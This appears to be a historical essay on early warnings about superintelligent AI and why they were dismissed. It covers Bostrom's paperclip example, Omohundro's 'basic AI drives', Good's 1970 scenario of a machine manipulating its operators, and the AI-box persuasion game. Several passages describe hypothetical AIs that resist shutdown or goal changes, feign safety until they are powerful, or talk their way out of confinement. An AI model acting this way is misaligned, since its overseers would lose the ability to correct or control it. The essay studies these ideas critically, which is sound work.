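Yudkowsky had once believed in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. In the December 2004 email, he told SL4 that this had been a mistake. His parents and "a number of annoying other people" had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality, benevolence or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and still thought so in 2004. But he said that by arguing against it, he had set himself up to make the later mistake about AIs.

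He gave this account of his error some years later, and nobody can check what he was thinking at the time. But it would explain the plan he published in January 2000, in which he was desperate to get superintelligence built before nanotechnology. If he assumed a superintelligence would be good anyway, he had reason to care most about building it quickly.

By the spring of 2001 the Institute's publications no longer assumed that an AI would be kind. But according to the KurzweilAI article, as best anyone could then tell, making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with making an AI at all. Three and a half years later Yudkowsky had reversed that view as well. He wrote that hacking together a self-improving AI was "not an easy problem", but was easier than building a Friendly one. He missed the days when he had thought he could "throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem", because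 he would now use only algorithms whose workings he understood.

This second reversal may have done more than the first to make him a pessimist. A careful team can do a little extra work for safety and still finish in good time, but if a safe AI is harder to build than a dangerous one, somebody careless will probably finish first.

He started out expecting a rescue, so his warnings plainly didn't come from a predisposition to expect doom. But he had been confidently wrong about the central question only a few years before, which is a reason to treat his later confidence with some caution.

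### From paperclips to extinction

The people who gave the warnings had to show that indifference combined with great ability would get people killed, because a lack of benevolence alone does not make a machine dangerous. A pocket calculator, for example, has no benevolence and is harmless.

They began with stories about machines pursuing the wrong goal. Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, published in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002, listed "badly programmed superintelligence" among its dangers. In its example, we tell a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom's explanation was that the programmers had mistakenly made a subgoal, something worth having only for the sake of something else, into a final goal. In the paperclip version, a well-meaning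 team makes a big mistake in the goal system, and the machine converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Yudkowsky had used almost the same story in 2001, with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, as the question. He had an imaginary sceptic tell it, one who doubts that anyone can define friendliness. He replied that the story is alarming only because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, can see that the machine is behaving badly. People evidently have whatever it takes to make that judgement, and if an AI could fully understand it too, the problem might go away.

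In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's paper "The Basic AI Drives" gave a general argument that *most* goals are dangerous, which a few stories like these can't establish. By "drives" he meant tendencies that a sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers deliberately counteract them. His opening example was a robot that only wants to play good chess, but the reasoning doesn't depend on chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, because that would improve its game, and to prevent anyone from changing its goal, because it would then win fewer games.

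An AI's pursuit of resources could threaten human survival because people also need energy and matter. Yudkowsky and colleagues, summarising Omohundro, attributed the danger to "indifference, not malice". They wrote that a superintelligence might harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy because it had a better use for that energy than keeping us alive. Yudkowsky wrote in his risk chapter that an AI need neither love nor hate you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The 2010 paper also raised the possibility that an unsafe AI would imitate a safe one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

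Parts of this argument were much older. lukeprog quotes Good explaining in 1970 why nobody should count on the off switch. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and if necessary imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, just as they must watch that of politicians.

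Omohundro's reasoning improves on the stories, but it works best for goals that have no limit. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible can always use another planet, while one built to make only ten has much less reason to take one. Yudkowsky and colleagues responded to this by citing his further claim that many AIs will converge on a tendency to maximise something. How widely his argument applies depends heavily on whether that is true.

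Most of the goals a mind could have leave no room for us, but engineers don't choose goals at random. The danger depends on how close they can get to the goal they intend, and how much harm a near miss would do. Bill Hibbard disagreed with the Institute about how to give an AI the intended goal. In 2003 the claim that most goals conflict with human survival was still an assertion, though well illustrated. Omohundro supported it in 2008, and Bostrom restated it in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

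### Designing safety in beforehand

Alon Halevy told *Wired* in 2001 that friendliness would be relatively easy to add once a machine was intelligent. The Institute's KurzweilAI article, published two weeks later, contained an answer that used an example about painting cars.

An AI in a car factory might have the final goal of painting cars green, and be able to understand and change its own programming. If the factory then decided it wanted red cars, the AI would predict that letting the programmers change its goal would lead it to paint cars red. That would be a bad outcome by its current goal, because fewer cars would be green, so it would resist. It would understand what the programmers wanted, and greater intelligence would only help it resist better.

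The proposed solution was to make the AI treat its goals as it treats facts, as probably right but open to correction. If a programmer tells a well-designed AI that the sky is blue and later adds that it is dark at night, the AI updates its belief. It could likewise treat "paint cars green" as its best current guess at what people meant. Someone has to build this in early, because an AI that takes its goal to be correct by definition will resist this change, just as it would resist a change to red paint. The article compared this with the Y2K bug, because giving years four digits is trivial for a programmer who thinks of it at the start but very expensive to do later.

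Bostrom found the same reasoning somewhat reassuring. He argued that a superintelligence that starts with a friendly top goal can be relied on not to remove it deliberately, because a friend who seeks to become someone who wants to hurt you isn't your friend. In a 2010 summary, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people. A superintelligence would keep bad goals as firmly as good ones, which is why so much depends on the goals it starts with.

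Both versions of the argument assume a mind with a definite top goal. Bostrom conceded that humans may not have one, because their drives compete, and he recommended building a superintelligence that does. If real AIs turned out to have competing drives like ours, the argument would apply to them less directly.

The argument also assumes that nobody can overpower the machine. The KurzweilAI article admitted that an "infantlike" AI that fought its programmers wouldn't have much luck. The danger begins only later, so the case for solving everything in advance is strongest if AI passes quickly from infancy to superhuman ability. All the uncertainty about r therefore applies to that case too.

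Bostrom thought that a confined AI might persuade someone to release it even if it could communicate only by text. He cited "preliminary experimental evidence" from a game in which Yudkowsky played the AI and tried to persuade a volunteer to let him out. A role-playing game with a few volunteers is weak evidence, but it counts a little against anyone who is certain that no argument could persuade them.

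Yudkowsky refused to rely on confinement or on keeping the AI ignorant. He wrote that methods that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs might work very well for a while but would "fail utterly in the long term". He called this a conservative assumption in the safety engineer's sense, which is nearly the reverse of the forecaster's. A conservative safety engineer assumes that AI might need safeguards in five years, even when a conservative forecaster says it is thirty years away.

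This outlook explains why Yudkowsky, in a footnote in *Creating Friendly AI*, treated paranoia as a job requirement for programmers working on friendliness. He wrote that such a programmer would keep "a professionally paranoid awareness of the risks" even if all the evidence so far had been reassuring.

### Small chances and enormous stakes

Bostrom argued in 2002 that even a chance of about 1 percent of an existential disaster would merit very serious attention, because so much was at stake. His own subjective opinion was that putting the chance below 25 percent would be misguided.

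The warnings relied on ordinary expected-value reasoning, which multiplies how bad an outcome is by how likely it is. With about six billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction is as bad, by this measure, as the certain loss of 60 million lives. Bostrom noted that counting the welfare of future generations multiplies the harm again. People also could not learn from experience, as they had with car accidents and epidemics, because nobody would be left to learn from the first existential disaster. Yet Bostrom could find more scholarly work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks.

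His 25 percent covered every kind of existential disaster. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth in his rough ranking of ways intelligent life could be wiped out suddenly, behind deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. Including the simulation scenario probably didn't help him with sceptical readers. He gave no separate figure for AI, and he said the 25 percent was an opinion. But 1 percent is not a fantastically small probability, and people insure their houses against less likely losses.

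A sceptic who calls the chain of five claims very improbable because every link is doubtful may be counting the same doubt more than once, a mistake Yudkowsky illustrated with a coin. Suppose there is an even chance that a coin is biased to land heads nine times in ten. The chance that it is biased and lands heads three times running is 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36 percent. Counting the doubt about the bias again at every toss gives (0.5 × 0.9)³, or about 9 percent, which is wrong because the coin is either biased for all three tosses or for none. In the same way, doubt about whether machines will ever surpass us should count only once. Doubts about separate matters do multiply, though. A reader who gave each of the first four claims an independent 70 percent chance would get 24 percent for all four, which is far from certain but also far above the level at which Bostrom thought people should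 pay attention.

This reasoning justifies paying attention, but not any particular course of action. Bostrom supported developing the technology, and recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" to minimise the overall risk. He thought that someone would build it sooner or later if it was feasible, and that a good superintelligence could protect us from dangerous nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to protect us from a bad superintelligence. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive the risks of both. Good had gone further, opening his 1965 paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

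Bostrom's conclusion depends on how much extra safety work would help, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving nanotechnology and a 70 percent chance of surviving superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance of surviving both is 70 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. But if the extra years of safety work raised the chance of surviving superintelligence from 70 to 90 percent, waiting would be slightly better, at 72 percent. "As soon as possible" and "with great care" conflict, and Bostrom didn't say how much delay the care was worth.

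## Why was dismissal so easy?

Probably few of the people who laughed at the warnings had seen them set out as a chain of five claims. Most had come across a forecast with a date on it, a comparison with a film, or a 21-year-old who thought he could save the world. Critics usually say people laughed because the case was weak, while those who gave the warnings usually say it was because of how human minds deal with unfamiliar dangers. Some evidence supports each explanation, and both could be true of the same reader.

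### Forecasts that had failed

McCullagh (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, his *Wired* article on the Singularity Institute, joked that AI had been a decade or less away for the last 40 years. Muehlhauser (2016) later checked that reputation for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, by reading the old forecasts in their original context. (This is the Luke Muehlhauser who wrote as lukeprog.)

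Some of the forecasts were as bad as people remember. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, but by 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

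Other famous examples are weaker than they look. Simon predicted, in a line Muehlhauser dates to 1960, that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. People could keep that kind of advantage even if machines were better at everything, so the context softens the forecast without cancelling it. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article contains at least one basic factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

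The enthusiasts were also a minority by the early 1970s. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32 percent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 percent later. By 2000, only the first group's forecast had failed.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early failures had made them cautious. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly in expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. A later search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Hans Moravec.

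McCullagh's joke was unfair to the researchers of his day, most of whom had stopped predicting dates a generation earlier. But their silence probably hurt the warnings more than the joke did. Someone wondering in 2001 whether to worry would have found very few AI researchers discussing the question and a small circle of futurists discussing it constantly. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005, so nobody could say whether researchers were silent out of disbelief or embarrassment.

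This record is the critics' best evidence. Readers who had seen several predicted dates pass were right to discount the next one, and the people giving the warnings kept predicting new dates.

### Electronic brains and killer robots

Specialists had been playing down talk of thinking machines since the first computers appeared. When British newspapers wrote about "electronic brains" in 1946, the mathematician Douglas Hartree protested in a letter to *The Times* that the phrase was misleading, because people had to do all the thinking for the machine beforehand. He was right about the machines of 1946, but the same reply is less convincing for a program that learns or rewrites itself. Still, it was short, came from experts, and was easy to repeat. The 1970 *Life* article reported that many computer scientists regarded talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla", but the article has so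 many errors that it isn't a reliable source for anyone's opinions.

By 2000 most people knew the idea from films. McCullagh thought Yudkowsky's earnest hopes came more from science fiction than from computer science, and compared him to a character in a story. The connection to science fiction was real, since Yudkowsky told McCullagh that he had found his life's work at eleven, on page 47 of a novel by Vernor Vinge.

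Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, complained that many media stories about AI cited the Terminator films as if they were documentaries. He thought reporters treated the plot as something that had happened once and might well happen again, rather than as prophecy. He called this mistake "generalization from fictional evidence".

If he was right, the films should have made people more afraid of machines, though perhaps of the wrong kind. His theory therefore explains why readers might fear the idea better than it explains why they laughed at it. Those who laughed may have first seen the idea in a film and assumed it was only fiction.

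### The people giving the warnings

McCullagh introduced Yudkowsky as a self-proclaimed "genius" who had opted out of high school and college and had done little programming. According to the article, he had skipped a traditional adolescence because he believed unfriendly AI might arrive as early as tomorrow. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if "tomorrow was the Final Dawn", after which something would reshape the Earth and Sun into computing elements.

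When one researcher started up a program that he hoped would behave like an AI, Yudkowsky estimated a 5 percent chance that the Singularity was about to happen. Nobody can check a single estimate like that, but anyone who gave twenty such programs an independent 5 percent chance each would be claiming a 64 percent chance that at least one would transform the world. Researchers had tried a great many such programs by 2001.

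McCullagh also quoted from essays by Yudkowsky, who was drawing up guidelines for human safety. In one, Yudkowsky declared that his first allegiance was to the Singularity and not to humanity. In another, he wrote that he thought he could save the world because "I'm the only one who can make the effort". The article also included a calmer remark, that if AI took another fifty years, people would have fifty years to plan for it, but few readers probably remembered it after reading about the Final Dawn.

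Critics collected similar stories. In the comments under *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a post on the blog Amor Mundi, a critic signing as jimf wrote from memory that Michael Wilson had reproached himself on SL4 in 2004 for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to code an AI, and that nobody on the list found this outrageous. jimf declined to look up the post, so this is a hostile reader's recollection from three years later. A post by Wilson from 1 October 2004 confirms only that he was writing on the list that year.

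jimf concluded that people on SL4 believed an amateur might create a dangerous AI by accident over the holidays, and put the probability at "a fat zero". A commenter called Utilitarian, who took the risks of AI seriously, agreed that it was close to zero. Utilitarian also conceded that some advocates of near-term AI had been "visibly miscalibrated for years".

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) told a very similar story about an unnamed would-be AI builder who, once persuaded that friendliness mattered, cried out that he had almost destroyed the world. The resemblance makes jimf's memory somewhat more believable, but the man may not have been Wilson. Yudkowsky wrote that when he saw in late 2002 what was wrong with his own 1997 AI proposals, he decided that saying that he too had almost destroyed the world "would have been too prideful".

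Yudkowsky decided that he was not ready to write code, and he thought that admitting this greatly lowered a person's status among AI researchers. The lay public and other researchers wanted to see programmers at work, or at least a start-up looking for money. One commenter replied, "Yadda yadda yadda, show us the code", and then said he was kidding. Another wrote in earnest that researchers were ignoring Yudkowsky because his method was "vague to the point of uselessness" and he had put himself in a position where nobody could ever test him.

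The serious commenter had a point, because by then the Institute had been working on Friendly AI for eight years without producing a system that anyone outside could try. Outsiders had little to judge its work by except Yudkowsky's confidence.

Who gave the warnings can't fully explain why they were dismissed, though, because people also mocked the warnings of Hawking and Joy, who had excellent credentials. In *The Singularity*, a philosopher's examination of the intelligence explosion, Chalmers (2010) noted that Good's 1965 article went largely unappreciated even though Good was an eminent academic.

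Experts could be just as quick to dismiss an outsider who thought AI was going badly. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the field's methods. AI researchers hardly responded to it, and when they did, they often misrepresented it. Muehlhauser read the critique half a century later and judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He admitted that he had expected little from a philosopher who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger.

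### Did the warnings put people off?

A claim that sounded unbelievable might have put people off the whole subject of existential risk. In 2010, a graduate student in pure mathematics posted *Existential Risk and Public Relations* on Less Wrong, a discussion site that the Singularity Institute had created. The post argued that a listener who finds one of a speaker's claims unbelievable makes a half-conscious mental note against everything the speaker stands for. If the speaker is known for talking about existential risk, the note becomes "Boo for existential risk reduction!" People who never heard the original claim may then avoid the subject too, so as not to look like believers.

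The student cited Yudkowsky's answer to the question of what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky said that a colleague, Michael Vassar, would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and another would have to recognise a new Eliezer Yudkowsky if one appeared. Even if Yudkowsky's work was that important, listeners had no way to verify it, and people are very suspicious of anyone who seems to be grabbing status. The student concluded that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk by saying such things, and advised donors to withhold money until the Institute's staff took more care.

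The evidence for this was thin. Nobody had measured the Institute's effect, and the student relied mainly on the views of smart people met at graduate school. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. Carl Shulman, who also wrote about these risks, accepted that the Institute had done some harm of this kind but thought its overall effect was positive.

One commenter's experience partly fits the theory. Yudkowsky's writing had helped persuade this reader that technological risks deserved much more attention, but the reader kept running into things on the site that "set off various red flags". Others may have been put off by the site's manner and left before they got to the arguments.

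The student had also written to Vassar and understood him to think that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting, though the student acknowledged that this might be a misunderstanding. If Vassar did think this, it was a poor way to choose allies, because busy, sensible people need some way to decide which unlikely-sounding claims to investigate.

In February 2014 the student added a note to the post, writing that it had relied on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the Institute. The student still considered the post's concerns legitimate, but less important than they had seemed and no longer applicable to the organisation, by then called MIRI. The student thus withdrew much of the criticism of the Institute, but not the claim about how listeners react.

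### Mental shortcuts

Yudkowsky's 2006 paper gives the fullest version of the other explanation, that people are bad at thinking about dangers of this kind. They tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall a human extinction. Yudkowsky cited research on people living on flood plains, who refuse even heavily subsidised flood insurance. They seem not to worry about floods worse than any they have experienced.

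People's feelings about a harm also don't grow in proportion to its size. In one experiment, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to pay for nets that stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, people who heard that 2,000 birds died each year offered $80, those who heard 20,000 offered $78, and those who heard 200,000 offered $88, only a tenth more than the first group for a hundred times as many birds. Bostrom's argument for taking a 1 percent risk of extinction seriously depends on multiplying that risk by billions of lives, which people evidently don't do by instinct.

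The prospect of extinction may trigger what Yudkowsky called "a different mode of thinking". He observed that people who would never dream of hurting a child hear about an existential risk and say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

People also tend to assume that a technology with large benefits has small risks, especially when they know little about it. Yudkowsky gave himself as an example, saying he had once expected the greatest benefits of all from AI and that it had given him "not the least anxiety". This tendency could explain why enthusiasts on the Extropians list dismissed the danger, but it is a weaker explanation for sceptics who expected little from AI.

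The most relevant shortcut seems to be rejecting an idea because it sounds absurd. In the discussion under *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, one commenter said that part of Less Wrong's mission was to help people overcome this "absurdity heuristic". Another replied that it would be more useful to practise on absurd-sounding ideas that plenty of data supports. This commenter thought predictions like the Singularity rested mostly on "just different heuristics".

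That reply identifies the main weakness of the bias explanation. The experiments show that people make these mistakes about birds, floods and insurance, but not that Kilty or the anonymous researcher in *Wired* made them about AI. A person can also reject a claim because it sounds absurd and still be right.

Some of the biases should also make the warnings *more* persuasive than they deserve to be. In one study, professional forecasters gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone, even though adding a detail can never make a story more likely. People also overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. Seven independent events that are each 90 percent likely will all happen only about 48 percent of the time. Yudkowsky pointed out that humanity could die out in many separate ways,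 which would tend to make people underestimate the total risk. But the warning about AI depends on several claims all being true, so a sympathetic reader might easily overestimate its probability, particularly after a vivid story about paperclips.

Yudkowsky warned that people who learn about biases and look for them only in their opponents become slower to change their own minds. He told readers he might have harmed them by teaching them one more bias "of which to accuse people". The position the student attributed to Vassar comes close to this misuse of his list.

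### Academic caution

Chalmers offered a milder explanation. He would have expected philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers to take a great interest in the singularity, and he suggested that its "highly speculative flavor" may have kept them away. He called their resistance a shame. His one-sentence explanation was a guess, but it fits what else we know about the field.

AI researchers had their own reasons to be careful about their field's reputation. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984 he chaired a panel where senior researchers, worried about the excitement over expert systems, introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse that might follow. People who had spent years trying to recover from the field's failed promises were unlikely to volunteer to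 discuss machines that might end the world.

Academics also had little published work to respond to. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* through his own institute, without journal peer review. On *Talk:Friendly artificial intelligence*, the discussion page for Wikipedia's article on the subject, one volunteer editor thought the article was close to deserving deletion because it described "apparently one man's pet project". Bostrom had published papers in journals, but there would be few others as long as academics stayed away, and the shortage gave other academics a reason to stay away too.

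Chalmers avoided the problem of failed forecasts by giving much less precise dates. Vinge had predicted smarter-than-human minds between 2005 and 2030, and Yudkowsky had named 2021 in a 1996 article that he later marked obsolete. Chalmers said only that human-level AI would come "before long", which he defined as within centuries. He would have been surprised to see it within thirty years but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Readers who had learned to distrust near dates could therefore examine his argument without having to accept a near date.

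Chalmers's article then drew a substantial response. His follow-up, *The Singularity: A Reply*, acknowledges 26 contributions to a symposium on it. The journal had solicited commentaries, so the number doesn't show that academics had spontaneously changed their minds. But the central argument was still recognisably Good's from 1965, and many academics responded to it once a respected philosopher had put it in numbered premises and a journal had asked for their views.

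### Asteroids

Astronomers who worried about asteroids hitting the Earth also used to complain of a "giggle factor". They too were talking about a disaster on a scale no one had witnessed, and that people associated with science fiction.

Physical evidence did much to change this. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues reported that rock from the time the dinosaurs died out contained unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. In 1991 geologists identified a huge buried crater of about the right age in Mexico. In July 1994 astronomers watched the pieces of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks, some about as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find, within ten years, 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Hollywood released two films about impacts that same year, and the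 search went ahead anyway, so people can take a warning seriously even when it is associated with films.

Human psychology presumably didn't change between 1980 and 1998, but the evidence improved enormously. That supports the critics, who would expect people to stop laughing once the evidence was good. But scientists learned much less about the danger to the Earth from the Jupiter collision than from the crater, and the collision still seems to have done a great deal to make the subject respectable. Yudkowsky's account would predict this, because people could now picture an impact.

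People warning about superintelligent AI in 2000 had no evidence comparable to the craters and the 1994 comet collision with Jupiter that supported warnings about asteroids. They couldn't count past intelligence explosions to estimate how often one happens, or track a dangerous machine as it approached. They also needed AI researchers to listen, which meant asking them to consider that their own life's work might be the danger. Astronomers didn't face that difficulty, because their work doesn't create asteroids. Deep Blue's victory was probably the closest thing AI had to the Jupiter collision, but the public saw it as a machine that could play chess.

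## What were the best objections, and were they answered?

John Holland doubted that success at chess was much of a guide to how soon machines would think. He had invented genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a kind of artificial breeding. He explained his doubts on 1 April 2000 at the Stanford symposium on spiritual robots, which one Slashdot reader had taken for a hoax. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, an attendee's account, puts the crowd at 700 to 800. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, people who couldn't get into the lecture hall packed a second room to watch on video.

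The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised the day. Besides Holland, he invited Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the computer scientist John Koza, the astronomer Frank Drake and Kevin Kelly of *Wired*. None of them denied that intelligent machines were eventually possible. Hofstadter admitted this was partly because he hadn't invited any serious naysayers, so the panel's agreement doesn't show what researchers in general believed. But because the panelists agreed on this, any who objected had to find fault with something else.

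### Faster computers and better programs

Holland objected that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law", the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He compared chess with Go, which has far more possible positions, and pointed out that a slightly bigger board would cancel the gains from faster computers.

The arithmetic supports him. Each point on a Go board is empty, black or white, so a board with n lines each way has at most 3^(n²) arrangements. Going from the standard 19 lines to 20 adds 39 points, which multiplies that maximum by 3^39, or about 4 × 10^18. A program that had to examine every arrangement would need its speed to double 62 times to finish in the same time, which would take 93 years at one doubling every eighteen months.

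Holland's example of Go shows that speed alone isn't enough. But people play Go without examining every arrangement, so better methods must exist. In 2016 a program that had learned which moves were worth considering beat one of the world's best players. The example leaves open how long it might take to find the right method.

Holland also explained why genetic algorithms, his own technique, wouldn't easily produce a mind. A genetic algorithm keeps the programs that score best, and for something as broad as intelligence it is often unclear what to score. He meant this as a reason to expect slow progress, but it could equally support the fear that a powerful machine would pursue the wrong goal, since a builder who doesn't know what to reward may reward the wrong thing.

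At Stanford, Kurzweil answered that engineers could scan the human brain and reproduce its workings in silicon, so nobody would have to invent the software from scratch. That replaces one unsolved research problem with another. In *Promise and Peril*, an article published that October, Kurzweil (2000) argued more generally that forecasters wrongly assume progress will continue at today's pace. He thought the pace doubled about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years' worth of change at the rate when he wrote. The arithmetic is roughly right, since counting each decade at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. But nobody has a unit for measuring progress in general, and Holland's point was that software hadn't kept pace with hardware. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos made the same point in *Technology Review*, writing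 that faster chips won't necessarily be smarter (excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*).

Holland had the stronger argument about dates in this exchange. He said that predictions thirty years ahead had always failed unless a strong theory supported them, and neither Kurzweil nor Moravec had a strong theory of intelligence. But Holland also had no such theory to support his own expectation that machine intelligence would take longer than the century under discussion at the symposium.

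Some philosophers went further and denied that a mind could run on a computer. One argument from the middle of the decade starts from the premise that if thinking is computation, the world's best scientists will build a machine with human mental powers within n years of starting in 1950. After more than fifty years, they had no machine that could talk like a bright toddler, so, the argument goes, thinking isn't computation. But nobody knew what n was, so the lack of such a machine didn't establish that conclusion. A machine might also be dangerous without having a mind like ours, just as a chess program can win without knowing that it is playing.

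This objection weakened Joy's essay more than the warning in general. Joy relied partly on a passage by Kaczynski, which supposes that scientists have built machines that do everything better than people. It then argues that either people will let the machines make more and more decisions until no one can switch them off, or a small elite will keep control and have no use for anyone else. Because the passage assumes that such machines are built, it gives no reason to expect them. Even if they were built, neither outcome would be certain, since people might keep the means to manage without them or share control of them more widely.

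### Society as a brake

On 13 April 2000, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, published *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, which disputed Joy's whole way of predicting. They argued that he could see the technology clearly but not the courts, governments, protest movements and markets that would shape it.

Brown and Duguid's favourite example was nuclear power. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), a longer version of their reply, they recalled that in 1940 a physicist at the California Institute of Technology predicted cars powered by a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but it had around 100. Regulation, cost, accidents and worried neighbours had all limited construction. Genetically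 modified food seemed to be following the same course. Companies in the field had looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, but then consumers boycotted their products and Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

Brown and Duguid accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though the first step made all the others trivial. They thought Joy did this when he called the move from one intelligent robot to a robot species a small step. They argued that robots couldn't learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense of a five-year-old. They also reported that experts at a conference called Humanoids 2000 had rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings on a scale from zero to five, and had collectively answered zero. That was a surprisingly confident answer, since the question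 set no time limit. It is the nearest thing to a poll of specialists from the period, but Brown and Duguid didn't report how many people answered.

Critics also responded to the fear of runaway copying. They argued that anything that reproduces depends on its surroundings, which people can change, as they did with sanitation and health codes. A virus that kills its host too efficiently also destroys its own surroundings. This argument is reassuring about seaweed and simple nanomachines, but much less so about a machine clever enough to notice what people are doing to its surroundings and respond.

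The nuclear comparison has a similar limit. Society slowed nuclear power partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which people survived and learned from. Bostrom was concerned about a disaster that would leave nobody to learn from it. More countries were also acquiring nuclear weapons while protest was slowing nuclear power.

Brown and Duguid's most interesting argument was that a warning can help prevent what it predicts, because a society that has heard it can act on it. They suggested that the warnings of Malthus, and later H. G. Wells, had done this. Malthus had expected population to grow 256-fold by 2000 while food production grew only ninefold, but population grew about sixfold and farming kept up. Brown and Duguid also blamed Malthus's exaggeration for the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century, and feared that overrating new dangers might lead to a loss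 of civil liberties.

If warnings work this way, they act as a brake only when people listen. Brown and Duguid accepted this, and ended their first article by saying that people should be grateful to Joy. Anyone who used the article as a reason to ignore him would have removed part of the mechanism its argument relied on.

### Giving up the technology

Few people defended Joy's proposed remedy. Late in the Stanford symposium, Kurzweil produced a mock press release in which Joy announced that he was giving up all software and hardware development because it might cause harm. According to Ceptual Institute, everyone laughed except Joy. Within half an hour, Kurzweil conceded that pursuing everything at full speed was probably naive too.

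Kurzweil's written reply was friendlier. He said that he shared Joy's concerns, had helped bring them to Joy's attention, and often defended Joy against people who called the technologies impossible. But he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology is the result of miniaturisation in thousands of separate projects, so there is no single programme to cancel. He said a ban would be "economic suicide" for any country that obeyed it, would deny treatment to cancer patients, and would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would do it.

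Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would agree not to build machines that could copy themselves in the wild, and might require any self-copying device to fetch its instructions from a secure central server. He took some comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he estimated at less than 0.1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks. But programmers built defences against viruses by failing repeatedly and trying again, which was possible because the viruses didn't kill anyone. Kurzweil replied that people would respond far more strongly to something lethal. Both of his examples of fine-grained relinquishment came from nanotechnology, and he proposed no equivalent for a machine more intelligent than its makers.

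The philosopher Max More was harsher. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to it, and that if only the responsible ones did, they would leave themselves defenseless against everyone else. People would also go on dying of diseases and old age that the forbidden technologies might cure. He granted that transhumanists had to keep working on the danger of unfriendly AI, and recommended that people merge with their machines so that there would be no "them" to fight.

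He then wrote that giving up the technology wouldn't be the most ethical choice even if it did improve humanity's chances of survival, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. Many readers who agreed with him about enforcement must have disagreed with him on this. His essay partly supports James Hughes's claim that the Extropians regarded catastrophic risks as acceptable given the rewards.

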